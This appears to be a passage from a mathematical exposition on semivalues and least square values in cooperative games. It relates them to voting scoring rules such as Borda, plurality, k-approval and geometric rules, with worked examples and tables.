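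The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank players differently, even in realistic cases. *Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions* (Merlin, Valognes and Pai, 2004) reproduces an example from the 1971 Victoria conference on amending the Canadian constitution. An amendment would have needed Ontario, Quebec, two of the four Atlantic provinces, and either all three prairie provinces or British Columbia and one prairie province. A coalition of provinces is worth 1 if it can pass an amendment and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each prairie province 4.17 per cent of the power and each Atlantic province 2.98 per cent. The Banzhaf value, rescaled to add up to 100, reverses the order, giving each prairie province 5.45 per cent and each Atlantic province 5.94 per cent.

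The reversal occurs because the Shapley value weights coalitions by size. An Atlantic province turns 24 losing coalitions into winning ones, and a prairie province turns 22, so equal weights favour the Atlantic province. But the prairie province's 22 include more large coalitions, one of which has eight members. With ten provinces, the Shapley value gives that coalition 14 times the weight of one with five members.

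### Regular semivalues and comparisons between two players

A semivalue is regular if all its weights are positive, so that every marginal contribution affects the payoff. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are regular, and so are the binomial semivalues with q strictly between 0 and 1. With three or more players, the binomial semivalues with q = 0 and q = 1 are not regular.

*An axiomatic characterization for regular semivalues* characterizes each regular semivalue using linearity, symmetry, a condition on players who add the same amount to every coalition, and an axiom about delegation. In the delegation axiom, player j hands contributions over to player i. The worth of a coalition with i but without j rises by some multiple of what j would have added, and the worth of a coalition with j but without i falls by some multiple of what j adds. The axiom requires i's payoff in the new game to equal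 the sum of i's and j's payoffs in the original game. The multiples depend on coalition size and differ between semivalues, so the axiom can identify a single one.

To rank players, only payoff differences matter. Take a coalition S of size s that contains neither i nor j. Player i can join S, with weight w_s, or S ∪ j, with weight w_(s+1), and the same holds for j with the roles exchanged. When we subtract j's payoff from i's, v(S) and v(S ∪ i ∪ j) cancel, which leaves

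φ_i(v) − φ_j(v) = Σ (w_s + w_(s+1)) [v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j)], summed over all S without i and j.

Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk, in *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games*, derive from this that a regular semivalue respects dominance, which means that if replacing j with i never lowers the worth of a coalition and raises it at least once, i gets a strictly higher payoff than j. Regularity is sufficient but not necessary, because the formula contains only sums of neighbouring weights. For example, the three-player semivalue with weights (0, 1/2, 0) also respects dominance, although two of its weights are zero.

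### Least square values

Instead of averaging contributions, one can look for payoffs that fit the worths of all coalitions as evenly as possible. Let x be a payoff vector with total v(N), and write x(S) for what the members of S get together. The excess of S is e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S), the amount its members would gain by leaving and sharing their own worth. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, studied the payoffs that minimise

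Σ μ(|S|) (e(S, x) − ē)², summed over all coalitions S,

where ē is the average excess and the size weights μ(1), ..., μ(m−1) are non-negative and not all zero. The excess of N is 0 for every efficient x, so N has no influence on the solution. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game* traces the approach to earlier work that had already obtained the Shapley value in this way.

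At the minimum, every player has the same weighted sum of excesses over the coalitions that contain them. If one player's sum were larger, moving a little payoff to that player from one with a smaller sum would improve the fit. Define

a_i = Σ μ(|S|) v(S), summed over all coalitions S other than N that contain i, and

α = C(m−2, 0) μ(1) + C(m−2, 1) μ(2) + ... + C(m−2, m−2) μ(m−1).

As Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, calculate, i's weighted sum of excesses is a_i − α x_i plus a term that is the same for everyone. Setting these sums equal and making the payoffs add up to v(N) gives

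x_i = v(N)/m + (a_i − ā)/α,

where ā is the average of the a_i.

For the salesmen with μ(1) = μ(2) = 1/2, α is 1 and the a_i are 8.5 for Andrew, 8.8 for Robert and 9.2 for John. The payoffs are 3.0, 3.3 and 3.7, the same as under the Shapley value. The excess is −0.2 for Andrew alone, 0.9 for Andrew with Robert and 0.3 for Andrew with John. These add up to 1.0, and the corresponding sums for Robert and John are also 1.0 each.

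Least square values satisfy linearity, symmetry, the projection axiom and efficiency. Instead of monotonicity, they satisfy the condition that if only one coalition's worth rises, none of its members loses. They can therefore assign negative payoffs even in monotonic games. For example, suppose every coalition containing player 1 or player 2 is worth 1, and player 3 alone is worth 0. With μ(1) = 1 and μ(2) = 0, players 1 and 2 get 2/3 each and player 3 gets −1/3.

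The choice of size weights affects the ranking of players as much as the choice of score vector affects the ranking of alternatives. Laruelle and Merlin prove that for any m − 1 least square values with linearly independent size weights, and any m − 1 rankings of the players assigned to them, there is a single game in which each value produces the ranking assigned to it.

### From semivalues to least square values, and back

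Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the ranking, so any semivalue can be made efficient without affecting the order of the players. The result is always a least square value, with size weights

μ(s) = w_(s−1) + w_s for s = 1, ..., m − 1.

The proof compares the payoffs of two players i and j under the least square formula. Coalitions that contain both players cancel, and with these size weights the remaining terms equal α⁻¹ times the difference between the two players' payoffs under the semivalue. The coefficient of w_s in α is C(m−2, s) + C(m−2, s−1) = C(m−1, s), so α = 1 by the normalisation of the weights. The shifted semivalue and the least square value are therefore equal, because they have the same differences between players and the same total.

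The Banzhaf payoffs of the salesmen add up to 11.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives the Shapley payoffs of 3.0, 3.3 and 3.7. With three players, both semivalues have size weights (1/2, 1/2), so they always produce the same ranking. With four players, the Shapley size weights are (1/3, 1/6, 1/3) and the Banzhaf size weights are (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), so their rankings can differ.

Merlin and colleagues note that several semivalues can lead to the same least square value. Raising w_0, w_2, w_4 and so on by a small amount and lowering the other weights by the same amount leaves the sum of each pair of neighbouring weights unchanged. It also preserves the normalisation, because the alternating sum of the binomial coefficients is zero. For three players, a change of 1/12 turns the Banzhaf weights into the Shapley weights.

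The converse fails, since some least square values don't come from any semivalue. Laruelle and Merlin give an example with four players and size weights (0, 1/2, 0). A semivalue with these size weights would need w_0 + w_1 = 0, w_1 + w_2 = 1/2 and w_2 + w_3 = 0. Since a semivalue's weights can't be negative, the first and third equations make all four weights 0, which contradicts the second. This least square value compares players only by the total worth of the pairs they belong to. A semivalue can't do that, because it uses the worth of a pair only when a player joins a single player or a pair, so it also gives weight to single players or to triples.

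Four is the smallest number of players for which a least square value may not come from a semivalue. With three players, the weights (μ(1), 0, μ(2)), rescaled to sum to 1, always give a suitable semivalue. With four, μ(2) = w_1 + w_2, where w_1 is at most μ(1) and w_2 is at most μ(3), so a least square value comes from a semivalue exactly when μ(2) ≤ μ(1) + μ(3).

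## From a ranking to a game, and from the game to a score vector

To apply a semivalue to a profile, we must first turn the profile into a game, which requires deciding what each set of alternatives is worth to the voters. García, Gutiérrez and Calvo Ramón (1999), in *Scoring rules*, made the alternatives the players, defined a "game of the alternatives" for every profile, and related scoring rules to the semivalues and least square values of that game.

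### The game of the alternatives

Laruelle and Merlin define the worth of a set S as the fraction of voters who rank every member of S above every alternative outside it. These are the voters whose |S| favourite alternatives are the members of S. Multiplying by the number of voters turns the fractions into head counts without affecting any ranking. We call the game in this form the top-set game.

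Of the twelve rankings of four outputs, five are a b c d, four are b c d a and three are d c a b. The worths are as follows, and all other sets are worth 0.

| Size of S | Worths |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a} 5, {b} 4, {d} 3 |
| 2 | {a, b} 5, {b, c} 4, {c, d} 3 |
| 3 | {a, b, c} 5, {b, c, d} 4, {a, c, d} 3 |
| 4 | {a, b, c, d} 12 |

Every annotator has exactly one top set of each size, so the worths in each row add up to 12. The same count would give the empty set a worth of 12, but a game must have v(∅) = 0. This convention is harmless because a different value would change all payoffs by the same amount.

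In the top-set game, an output often lowers a coalition's worth by joining it, whereas the salesmen of the previous section always sold more when a colleague joined them. Output d alone is worth 3, but d and a together are worth nothing, because no annotator has them as the top two. Laruelle and Merlin note that the game is generally not monotonic, and with four or more alternatives it never is. In a monotonic game, a pair is worth at least as much as either member, and so at least their average. Each alternative belongs to m − 1 pairs, so the worths of all pairs would have to add up to at least (m − 1)/2 times the number of voters. They add up to only the number of voters, which is too little when m is 4 or more. The monotonicity axiom for semivalues therefore never applies to this game directly, and an alternative can get a negative payoff.

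The core of a game is the set of all ways to divide v(N) that give each coalition at least its own worth. Here a must get at least 5, b at least 4 and d at least 3. These add up to 12, so only one division is possible. It also gives every larger set S at least its worth, because a voter whose top set is S has her first choice in S. According to Laruelle and Merlin, García and colleagues established that the core always consists of this one point. Using the core instead of the semivalues therefore leads to plurality.

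### From size weights to gaps

The top-set game of twelve annotators is the sum of twelve games with one annotator each. Semivalues are linear, so an output's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in those games. They are also symmetric, so its payoff in each game depends only on its place in that annotator's ranking. Any semivalue of the top-set game therefore gives an output points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. The same reasoning covers every game that is a sum over voters, provided that each voter's part depends only on her ranking and not on the names of the alternatives. This argument is closely related to the Smith and Young theorem, since merging two electorates adds their games, and linearity then yields reinforcement.

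The points follow from the definition of a semivalue. Take one voter and an alternative x in her place k.

- Joining S creates a top set of size j if S consists of the voter's top j alternatives except x. This is possible for j = k, ..., m. Since S has j − 1 members, x gains w_(j−1).
- Joining S destroys a top set of size j if S is the voter's top j and x is not in it. This is possible for j = 1, ..., k − 1, and x loses w_j.

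When x joins exactly the k − 1 alternatives ranked above it, one top set replaces another, and the gain and the loss cancel. In total, place k earns

s_k = (w_(k−1) + w_k + ... + w_(m−1)) − (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_(k−1)).

Moving down from place k to place k + 1 removes w_(k−1) from the first bracket and adds w_k to the second. The gap is therefore

g_k = w_(k−1) + w_k.

These sums are also the size weights of the least square value that ranks players as the semivalue does. Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, prove that these are the only weights on the worths of a player's coalitions that reproduce the semivalue's payoff differences in every game, except that the coalition of all players can have any weight. In the top-set game, the worths of the size-k sets containing x add up to T_k(x), the number of voters who have x in their top k. The weighted sum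 is then g_1 T_1(x) + ... + g_(m−1) T_(m−1)(x), which is x's total points under a scoring rule. A semivalue of this game therefore ranks outputs by a weighted sum of how often each is in the top one, top two and top three, and we can interpret it without imagining that outputs spoil each other's top sets.

Least square values fit the game even more closely than semivalues do. In the top-set game, the sum a_i in their formula equals μ(1) T_1(i) + ... + μ(m−1) T_(m−1)(i), so the size weights μ are the gaps. Laruelle and Merlin state the theorem of García and colleagues as a one-to-one correspondence between scoring rules and least square values in the games of the alternatives, ignoring the scale of the points and the constant. Putting all the weight on sets of size k gives k-approval. Semivalues produce only the rules whose gaps are sums of neighbouring non-negative weights, which leaves out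 some score vectors.

Laruelle and Merlin used the theorem to carry Saari's results over from elections to games. Different least square values can therefore give m − 1 contradictory rankings in a single game, even when the game comes from a profile. The limit on how many strict orders one profile can produce also carries over, so one four-player game can yield at most 18 of the 24 strict orders as the size weights vary.

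### Shapley and Banzhaf points

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so the gaps in points between consecutive places are equal, and in the top-set game it gives the same ranking as Borda for any number of alternatives. With four alternatives, the points from first to last place are 1/2, 1/4, 0 and −1/4.

For the Shapley value the gaps are

g_k = 1 / ((m−1) C(m−2, k−1)).

With three alternatives, both gaps are 1/2, so the rule is Borda again. With four, the gaps are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and the points are 2/3, 1/3, 1/6 and −1/6, which add up to 1 as efficiency requires. In the twelve rankings, b comes first with 3.83, a and c tie at 3.17, and d gets 1.83. Under Borda, c was slightly ahead of a. It loses that lead because the Shapley value gives less weight to the gap between second and third place, where c has its advantage. Seven annotators rank c in their top two, and only five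 rank a there.

The imbalance grows with the number of alternatives. With ten, the first and last gaps are 1/9 each, the gaps next to them are 1/72 each, and the middle gap is 1/630. The two outer gaps make up 84 per cent of the distance between first and last place, against 22 per cent under Borda, so the rule comes close to counting first places and subtracting last places. This is because the Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, split among all coalitions of that size. Each voter has just one top set of any given size, so a top set of middling size, which shares its weight with very many other coalitions, gets very little.

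Shapley points also have the practical drawback that adding an alternative every voter ranks last can change the winner. Suppose three voters rank y x z, one ranks x z y and two rank z x y. With three alternatives the Shapley ranking is Borda's, and x wins by 7 points to 6 for y and 5 for z. Now add a fourth alternative that all six voters rank last. The points become proportional to 4, 2, 1 and −1, and y wins with 15, against 14 for x and 13 for z. x still wins under the Banzhaf value, because Borda satisfies the condition on unanimous losers described earlier.

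### Binomial semivalues are geometric rules

For the binomial weights w_s = q^s (1−q)^(m−1−s), adding neighbours gives

g_k = q^(k−1) (1−q)^(m−k) + q^k (1−q)^(m−1−k) = q^(k−1) (1−q)^(m−1−k),

because the two terms have a common factor and what remains is (1−q) + q = 1. Each gap is therefore q/(1−q) times the gap above it. This is a geometric scoring rule with p = (1−q)/q.

The formula q = 1/(1+p) pairs each positive p with exactly one q strictly between 0 and 1, so the geometric rules are exactly the binomial semivalues of the top-set game, excluding q = 0 and q = 1. Those two values give the plurality and antiplurality rankings, respectively. For any fixed profile, a binomial semivalue gives the order of the Olympic medal count when q is positive and close enough to 0.

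The earlier conditions on p for the twelve rankings become conditions on q. Output a wins alone for q below about 0.19, b for q between about 0.19 and 0.61, and c for q above about 0.61. First places matter most when the random coalitions are small, and avoiding last places matters most when they are large, which favours c.

The Shapley value averages the binomial semivalues over all q from 0 to 1, so its gaps are averages of geometric gaps. With four or more alternatives, these averages no longer form a geometric sequence, which is why adding a unanimous loser could change the Shapley ranking above, although it never changes a ranking based on geometric gaps.

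### Valuing a set by its best member

In the top-set game, a set has no value to a voter unless it matches her top choices exactly. A shopkeeper whose customers each buy a single brand might instead judge a selection of brands by each customer's favourite among them. In the best-member game, a voter values a set at m if it contains her favourite, at m − 1 if its best member is her second choice, and so on down to 1. The worth of the set is the sum of these values over all voters. Neither this game nor the pairwise one below comes from García and colleagues, but the score vectors of both can be calculated from the definitions.

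In the twelve rankings, d alone is worth 25 and {a, d} is worth 40, so adding output a to d contributes 15, whereas in the top-set game it sharply reduced the worth. The best-member game is monotonic, so no payoff is negative.

To find the points, note that a set earns one point from a voter for every j from 1 to m such that it has a member in her top j. An alternative x in place k can bring in the point for j only if j is at least k and the coalition it joins has nobody in the top j yet. Write π_j for the probability that a random coalition contains none of j − 1 given other alternatives. Then

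π_j = C(m−j, 0) w_0 + C(m−j, 1) w_1 + ... + C(m−j, m−j) w_(m−j),

s_k = π_k + π_(k+1) + ... + π_m, and g_k = π_k.

The gap below place k is the chance that a random coalition contains none of the k − 1 alternatives ranked above that place. Each step down the ranking adds one more alternative that the coalition must avoid, so the gaps never increase from top to bottom.

Under the Shapley value, alternatives arrive in random order, so π_j is the chance that x arrives before all of j − 1 particular others, which is 1/j. With four alternatives, the gaps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the points are (25, 13, 7, 3)/12. Under the Banzhaf value, each alternative is absent with probability 1/2, so π_j is 1/2^(j−1). The gaps are then 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the points are (15, 7, 3, 1)/8.

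Binomial semivalues give geometric rules in this game too, because π_j = (1−q)^(j−1), but here p = 1/(1−q), which is never below 1. At q = 0 an alternative's payoff is its worth on its own, and the ranking is Borda's. As q approaches 1, the ranking approaches the medal count. At q = 1 it is the plurality ranking, because adding an alternative to all the others improves the set only for voters who rank it first.

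In the best-member game, weight on large coalitions favours alternatives that are often first. This reverses its effect in the top-set game, where it favoured alternatives that are rarely last. Output a wins the best-member game for q above about 0.76, but won the top-set game for q below 0.19. Output c cannot win the best-member game under any semivalue, since it would need a last gap larger than the first. Whether a semivalue favours compromise candidates therefore depends on the game.

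### Counting pairs won against outsiders

A third game uses only pairwise comparisons. Let v(S) be the number of comparisons, across all voters, in which a voter prefers a member of S to an alternative outside S. The value of a single alternative is then its Borda total, which is 22 for b. The set of all alternatives has value 0 because no alternatives are outside it.

When x joins S, it brings its wins against those still outside. It also cancels the wins that members of S had over x. If h(x, y) is the number of the n voters who prefer x to y, the members of S had n − h(x, z) wins over x for each z in S. The marginal contribution is therefore

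Σ h(x, y) over y outside S ∪ x, minus Σ (n − h(x, z)) over z in S,

which simplifies to B(x) − n |S|, where B(x) is the Borda total of x.

For example, {a} is worth 18 and {a, b} is worth 28, so b adds 10 to {a}, which is 22 − 12. Since the subtracted term depends only on the size of S, every semivalue gives x the payoff B(x) minus n times the average size of a random coalition. Every semivalue therefore ranks the alternatives as Borda does, and the differences between payoffs equal the differences between Borda scores.

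The next table lists the payoffs of the four outputs in all three games. For the pairwise game, the average coalition size is 1.5 under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

| Game and semivalue | Points, first to last place | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-set, Shapley | (4, 2, 1, −1)/6 | 3.17 | 3.83 | 3.17 | 1.83 |
| Top-set, Banzhaf | (2, 1, 0, −1)/4 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
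| Best-member, Shapley | (25, 13, 7, 3)/12 | 13.17 | 14.50 | 10.50 | 9.83 |
| Best-member, Banzhaf | (15, 7, 3, 1)/8 | 11.00 | 12.25 | 8.00 | 7.75 |
| Pairwise, Shapley or Banzhaf | (3, 1, −1, −3)/2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −5 |

Output b always comes first and d last, but the order of a and c depends on the game, as does the spacing between scores. Under best-member Banzhaf points, c and d score almost the same, while a Borda count puts c much closer to a than to d.

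Bubboloni and Moretti also start from comparisons, but between whole coalitions. In one of their examples, teachers want to assess individual students but have only seen them work in groups. Let f(S, T) be the number of teachers who think group S did better than group T. The worth of S in the comparison game is the sum of f(S, T) − f(T, S) over all other groups T. Teachers need not compare every pair of groups, since missing comparisons count as 0.

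Suppose five teachers think student 1 alone did better than students 2 and 3 together, three think the opposite, and one thinks students 2 and 3 did better than students 1 and 2. The Banzhaf value gives the three students 1/2, −1 and −1/2, and the Shapley value gives them 5/6, −2/3 and −1/6. The Shapley value is 1/3 higher for each student, so both values produce the same ranking, as they always do for three players.

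Rankings of single alternatives fit this framework if only one-member coalitions are compared, with f({x}, {y}) = h(x, y). The worth of {x} is then x's wins minus its losses, or 2B(x) − n(m−1), and larger sets are worth 0. In the twelve rankings, the worths are 0 for a, 8 for b, 2 for c and −10 for d. Because the worths add up to 0, x's payoff under a semivalue is (w_0 + w_1) times the worth of {x}. The semivalue again gives Borda's ranking, unless both weights are 0, in which case all alternatives tie.

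### Games built on majority results

Semivalues do not lead to scoring rules if the worth of a set is not a sum over voters. In *The Ranking Problem of Alternatives as a Cooperative Game* (Kondratev and Mazalov, 2015), a coalition of candidates and the remaining candidates each nominate one of their members. The side whose nominee more voters prefer gets 1, and each side gets 1/2 in a draw. Both sides may choose their nominee at random, and a coalition's worth is the highest average payoff it can guarantee against the other side's best reply. The Shapley value of this game ranks the candidates.

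In the twelve rankings, {a, c} faces {b, d}. Output a beats b but loses to d, and c beats d but loses to b. Neither coalition has an output that beats both of the other's, so each does best by nominating one of its two outputs at random with equal probability, and each coalition is worth 1/2. The coalition {a, b} is worth 1 because b beats both c and d. The scores computed from all coalitions are 5/12 for b, 3/12 each for a and c, and 1/12 for d.

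Kondratev and Mazalov prove that their ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first, which no scoring rule can do. But if there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a payoff of 1 and everyone else gets 0, so the method doesn't rank the rest. They also try five other versions of the game, most of which use the number of votes and not just who wins. Four still put Condorcet winners first.

More information about votes does not always improve the ranking. Suppose k voters rank a b c and one voter ranks c a b, with k at least 2. If a side's payoff is the number of votes for its nominee, the Shapley values are k for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. Candidate c therefore finishes above b for every such k, although only one voter prefers c to b. Under a scoring rule with positive gaps, b would finish above c once k was large enough, because continuity ensures that a large enough group of voters with the same ranking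 gets that ranking as the result.

The 2010 Formula 1 season, which Kondratev and Mazalov also analyse, shows how the nomination game differs from scoring rules. Sebastian Vettel won the championship with 256 points to Fernando Alonso's 252. If one ranks only the five leading drivers in each of the 19 races, Alonso and Vettel have five first places, three second places and two last places each. Vettel has five third places and four fourth places, while Alonso has four third places and five fourth places. Their totals therefore differ only by g_3, and Vettel is ahead under any points system that gives more for third than for fourth. Yet Alonso finished ahead of Vettel in 11 of the 19 races and ahead of each of the other three in 10 or 11. All six versions of the nomination game put Alonso first.

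A simpler game uses a directed graph of the majority results, with an arrow from the winner of each head-to-head contest to the loser. Games on such graphs can also rank teams in a league. A set of alternatives earns one point for each alternative that has lost at least once, and only to members of the set. The Shapley value then divides each point equally among the alternatives that beat the loser. In the twelve rankings, c and d share the point for beating a, a gets the point for b, b gets the point for c, and b and c share the point for d. The payoffs are 1.5 for b, 1 each for a and c, and 0.5 for d.

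A Condorcet winner always comes first in this game as well. It receives an equal share of every point that a rival earns, plus a share of the point for beating that rival. But the game ignores margins, so a 7 to 5 victory counts as much as a 12 to 0 victory. The game for two merged electorates is therefore not the sum of their separate games, and the argument from linearity fails.

### Does the choice of game decide everything?

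These correspondences may not mean much, because every scoring rule is a semivalue of some game. Knowing that a particular rule is one therefore tells us nothing about it. For any score vector, we can define the worth of a set as the total points of its members. This game is additive, so by the projection axiom every semivalue gives each member its own points.

The objection is correct, so the correspondence is informative only if the game is fixed beforehand. The top-set game meets this condition because its worths are head counts and don't involve points. Once this game is accepted, the semivalue axioms restrict the possible gaps, and the remaining choice is how much weight to give coalitions of each size.

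The pairwise game does less well. Its worths can be rewritten as

v(S) = Σ B(x) over x in S, minus n |S| (|S| − 1)/2.

The first part is the additive game of Borda totals, and the second depends only on the size of S, so every semivalue returns Borda. This is a convincing argument for Borda only to someone who already thinks that a set deserves credit for each pair it wins, and the same credit for every pair.

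The best-member game assumes that a voter values every step between adjacent places equally. If the step between places k and k + 1 is worth δ_k instead of 1, the gap between their scores becomes δ_k π_k. With four alternatives and steps of 1, 2 and 3, for example when a set is worth 7, 6, 4 or 1 depending on its best member, the Shapley value gives equal gaps, which are Borda scores. Other choices of steps could give any other score vector from the Shapley value.

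Even the top-set game involves such a decision, because it gives a voter's top pair the same weight as her top single choice or her top three. If pairs counted double, the Shapley gaps for four outputs would change from 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 to 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which is again Borda. Counting every top set once is the simplest convention and needs no information beyond the rankings, but the same argument can be made for de Borda's equal steps.

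## Which scoring rules are not semivalues

Every semivalue of the top-set game ranks alternatives the same way as some scoring rule, but some scoring rules come from no semivalue of that game. A scoring rule with gaps g_k comes from a semivalue if and only if the m − 1 equations g_k = w_(k−1) + w_k can be solved for the m weights without making any weight negative. Normalisation adds no real restriction because it only fixes the scale of the weights.

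### Solving for the weights

Call the first weight t. The first equation then gives w_1 = g_1 − t, the second gives w_2 = g_2 − g_1 + t, and so on down to the last weight. Let B_p = g_1 − g_2 + g_3 − ... ± g_p be the alternating sum of the first p gaps, with B_0 = 0. The solution is

w_p = t − B_p for even p, and w_p = B_p − t for odd p.

So t must be at least every even-numbered sum and at most every odd-numbered sum. A semivalue with the given gaps exists exactly when no even-numbered sum, including B_0, exceeds any odd-numbered sum.

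With three alternatives this always holds. With four, it reduces to the condition already found for size weights,

g_2 ≤ g_1 + g_3.

A scoring rule can be a semivalue only if, when its points are rescaled to run from 1 down to 0, the drop from second to third place is at most 1/2. The drop is 1/3 under Borda and 1/5 under the Shapley points, but 1 under 2-approval, so 2-approval is not a semivalue.

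With more alternatives there are more conditions. Subtracting one alternating sum from another leaves a run of neighbouring gaps, so we can also check the gaps directly. In every odd-length run of three or more neighbouring gaps, the first, third, fifth and so on must add up to at least as much as the others. Checking only runs of three is not enough. With six alternatives and gaps of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, no gap exceeds the sum of its neighbours, but the second and fourth gaps add up to 4 and the other three only to 3.

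A scoring rule can fail to be a semivalue only if, going from first place to last, the gaps between consecutive scores grow at some point and shrink again further down. A semivalue can therefore produce any rule whose gaps never increase, never decrease, or shrink to a low point and then grow, as the Shapley gaps do. The Eurovision scale gives 12, 10 and 8 points, then one fewer per place down to 1, and 0 for all remaining songs. Its gaps never increase, so a semivalue can produce it.

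The k-approval rules with k from 2 to m − 2 are the clearest examples of scoring rules that are not semivalues. The gaps on both sides of g_k are zero, and a zero gap forces both of its weights to be zero. So w_(k−1) and w_k must both be zero, but they should sum to g_k, which is positive. For plurality, the same reasoning leaves only w_0, so the only semivalue that produces it is the one that gives each alternative its worth alone. Antiplurality comes only from the semivalue that gives each alternative its contribution to the set of all the others. No regular semivalue can produce a rule with a zero gap, so neither of these semivalues is regular.

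How much does the condition exclude? Suppose we draw the m − 2 points between first and last place at random between 0 and 1 and sort them. The gap lists that semivalues can produce form a cone, and splitting it into simplices gives its share of all gap lists as

(m − 1) / 2^(m−2).

This is 3/4 for four alternatives, 1/2 for five and about 3.5 per cent for ten. But the scales in common use are far from random, and many have gaps that never increase.

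### A test with three rankings

Suppose three voters rank four alternatives a b c d, c b a d and d c a b. Alternative a has one first place and two third places, while b has two second places and one last place. Their totals differ by

S(a) − S(b) = g_1 − g_2 + g_3.

So b finishes above a exactly when no semivalue of the top-set game produces the rule. This difference doesn't appear in the twelve rankings of four outputs, because 2-approval and Borda both give the order b, c, a, d there.

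Ranking b above a is not obviously a mistake. An editor with room for two of four poems can sensibly count how often each poem is in a reader's top two, because the difference between first and second place is irrelevant to that choice.

The exclusion of 2-approval depends on the monotonicity axiom, which requires a semivalue's weights to be non-negative. With weights of (−1/4, 1/4, 1/4, −1/4), the usual formula gives gaps of 0, 1/2 and 0, which is 2-approval. This value satisfies linearity, symmetry and the projection axiom. But in the game where every non-empty coalition is worth 1, it gives each player −1/4, although no player ever lowers a coalition's worth by joining it. Top-set games with four or more alternatives are never monotonic, so the axiom excludes 2-approval because of the values these weights give in games that no profile produces. Someone who only wants to rank alternatives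 has little reason to care about those games.

A semivalue that extends consistently to any number of players must meet a stricter condition. It is an average of binomial semivalues, so its gaps for four alternatives are averages of (1−q)², q(1−q) and q². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these gaps satisfy g_2² ≤ g_1 g_3, and conversely, every list of gaps that satisfies this inequality is such an average. The points 7, 5, 2 and 0 come from a semivalue for four players, but their gaps of 2, 3 and 2 violate the inequality, so they do not come from one that extends consistently to larger groups. Geometric rules, including Borda, satisfy the condition with equality. The Banzhaf value is the only consistent semivalue that produces Borda.

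### Least square values have no missing rules

Least square values produce every scoring rule in the top-set game, because their size weights are the gaps between consecutive scores and can be any non-negative numbers that are not all zero. Laruelle and Merlin state this theorem, due to García and colleagues, in matrix form. In column k of the matrix, the first k entries are m − k and the rest are −k. Multiplying the matrix by the list of size weights gives the score vector, up to a positive factor and a constant.

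Each column is k-approval with its points shifted to add up to zero. For four alternatives, the columns are (3, −1, −1, −1), (2, 2, −2, −2) and (1, 1, 1, −3). Every score vector is, up to a constant, a unique non-negative combination of these columns. With the size weights (0, 1/2, 0), an output gets half a point from every annotator who ranks it in the top two. Over the twelve rankings, a gets 2.5, b 4.5, c 3.5 and d 1.5, which add up to 12 as efficiency requires.

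This difference between the two families comes from their axioms, since least square values need not satisfy monotonicity. Minimising squared errors does not distinguish them, because Faigle and Grabisch (2016) prove in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* that every linear value, including every semivalue, solves some least squares problem.

### Fewer rules in the best-member game

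In the best-member game, where a voter values a set by its highest-ranked member, the gap g_k is the chance π_k that a random coalition avoids k − 1 given alternatives. To recover the weights, write down

w_0, g_(m−1), g_(m−2), ..., g_1,

starting with a free value for w_0 and then going up from the last gap to the first. Below this row, write the differences between neighbouring entries, then the differences of those differences, and so on. The first entries of the rows are w_0, w_1, ..., w_(m−1). This works because π_(m−i) is the sum of the terms C(i, s) w_s, and repeated differences undo sums of this form.

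For four alternatives,

- w_1 = g_3 − w_0
- w_2 = g_2 − 2 g_3 + w_0
- w_3 = g_1 − 3 g_2 + 3 g_3 − w_0

A suitable w_0 exists exactly when g_3 ≤ g_2, 2 g_2 ≤ g_1 + g_3 and 3 g_2 ≤ g_1 + 3 g_3. The gaps must never increase from top to bottom, and each decrease from one gap to the next must be no larger than the one before. Antiplurality fails the first inequality and 2-approval fails the second.

| Points for four places | Gaps | Weights, top-set game | Weights, best-member game |
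|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (plurality) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | (1, 1, 1) | (t, 1/4 − t, t, 1/4 − t) for t from 0 to 1/4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (2-approval) | (0, 1, 0) | none | none |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (antiplurality) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | none |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1/3, 0, 0) | none |

For four places, semivalues of the best-member game produce only about 10 per cent of all score vectors, compared with 75 per cent for the top-set game by the same measure. Every rule from the best-member game also arises in the top-set game, since the gaps between adjacent scores never increase from top to bottom.

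Least square values cover only slightly more scoring rules in the best-member game, 11 per cent. They must satisfy the first two inequalities but need not satisfy the third, which adds rules such as the one with points 3, 1, 0 and 0. They still can't produce 2-approval or antiplurality in this game, although they produce every scoring rule in the top-set game. Whether a scoring rule is a semivalue therefore depends on the game.

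### How far semivalues can disagree

Different semivalues of the top-set game mostly give different scoring rules, so they can rank the same outputs differently. Semivalues can also rank players differently in a convex game, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. The following example is by Laruelle and Merlin, with the worths of the pairs corrected to match the payoffs they report.

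| Coalition size | Worths |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1} 250, {2} 240, {3} 110, {4} 100 |
| 2 | {1,2} 714, {1,3} 728, {1,4} 616, {2,3} 616, {2,4} 686, {3,4} 840 |
| 3 | {1,2,3} 1705, {1,2,4} 1745, {1,3,4} 1755, {2,3,4} 1795 |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} 3500 |

The next table gives the payoffs under five least square values. The first three each use coalitions of a single size. The Banzhaf payoffs are shifted to add up to 3500, which does not change the ranking.

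| Value | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single players only | 950 | 940 | 810 | 800 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Pairs only | 854 | 833 | 917 | 896 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| Triples only | 830 | 870 | 880 | 920 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Shapley | 878 | 881 | 869 | 872 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Banzhaf, shifted | 872 | 869 | 881 | 878 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

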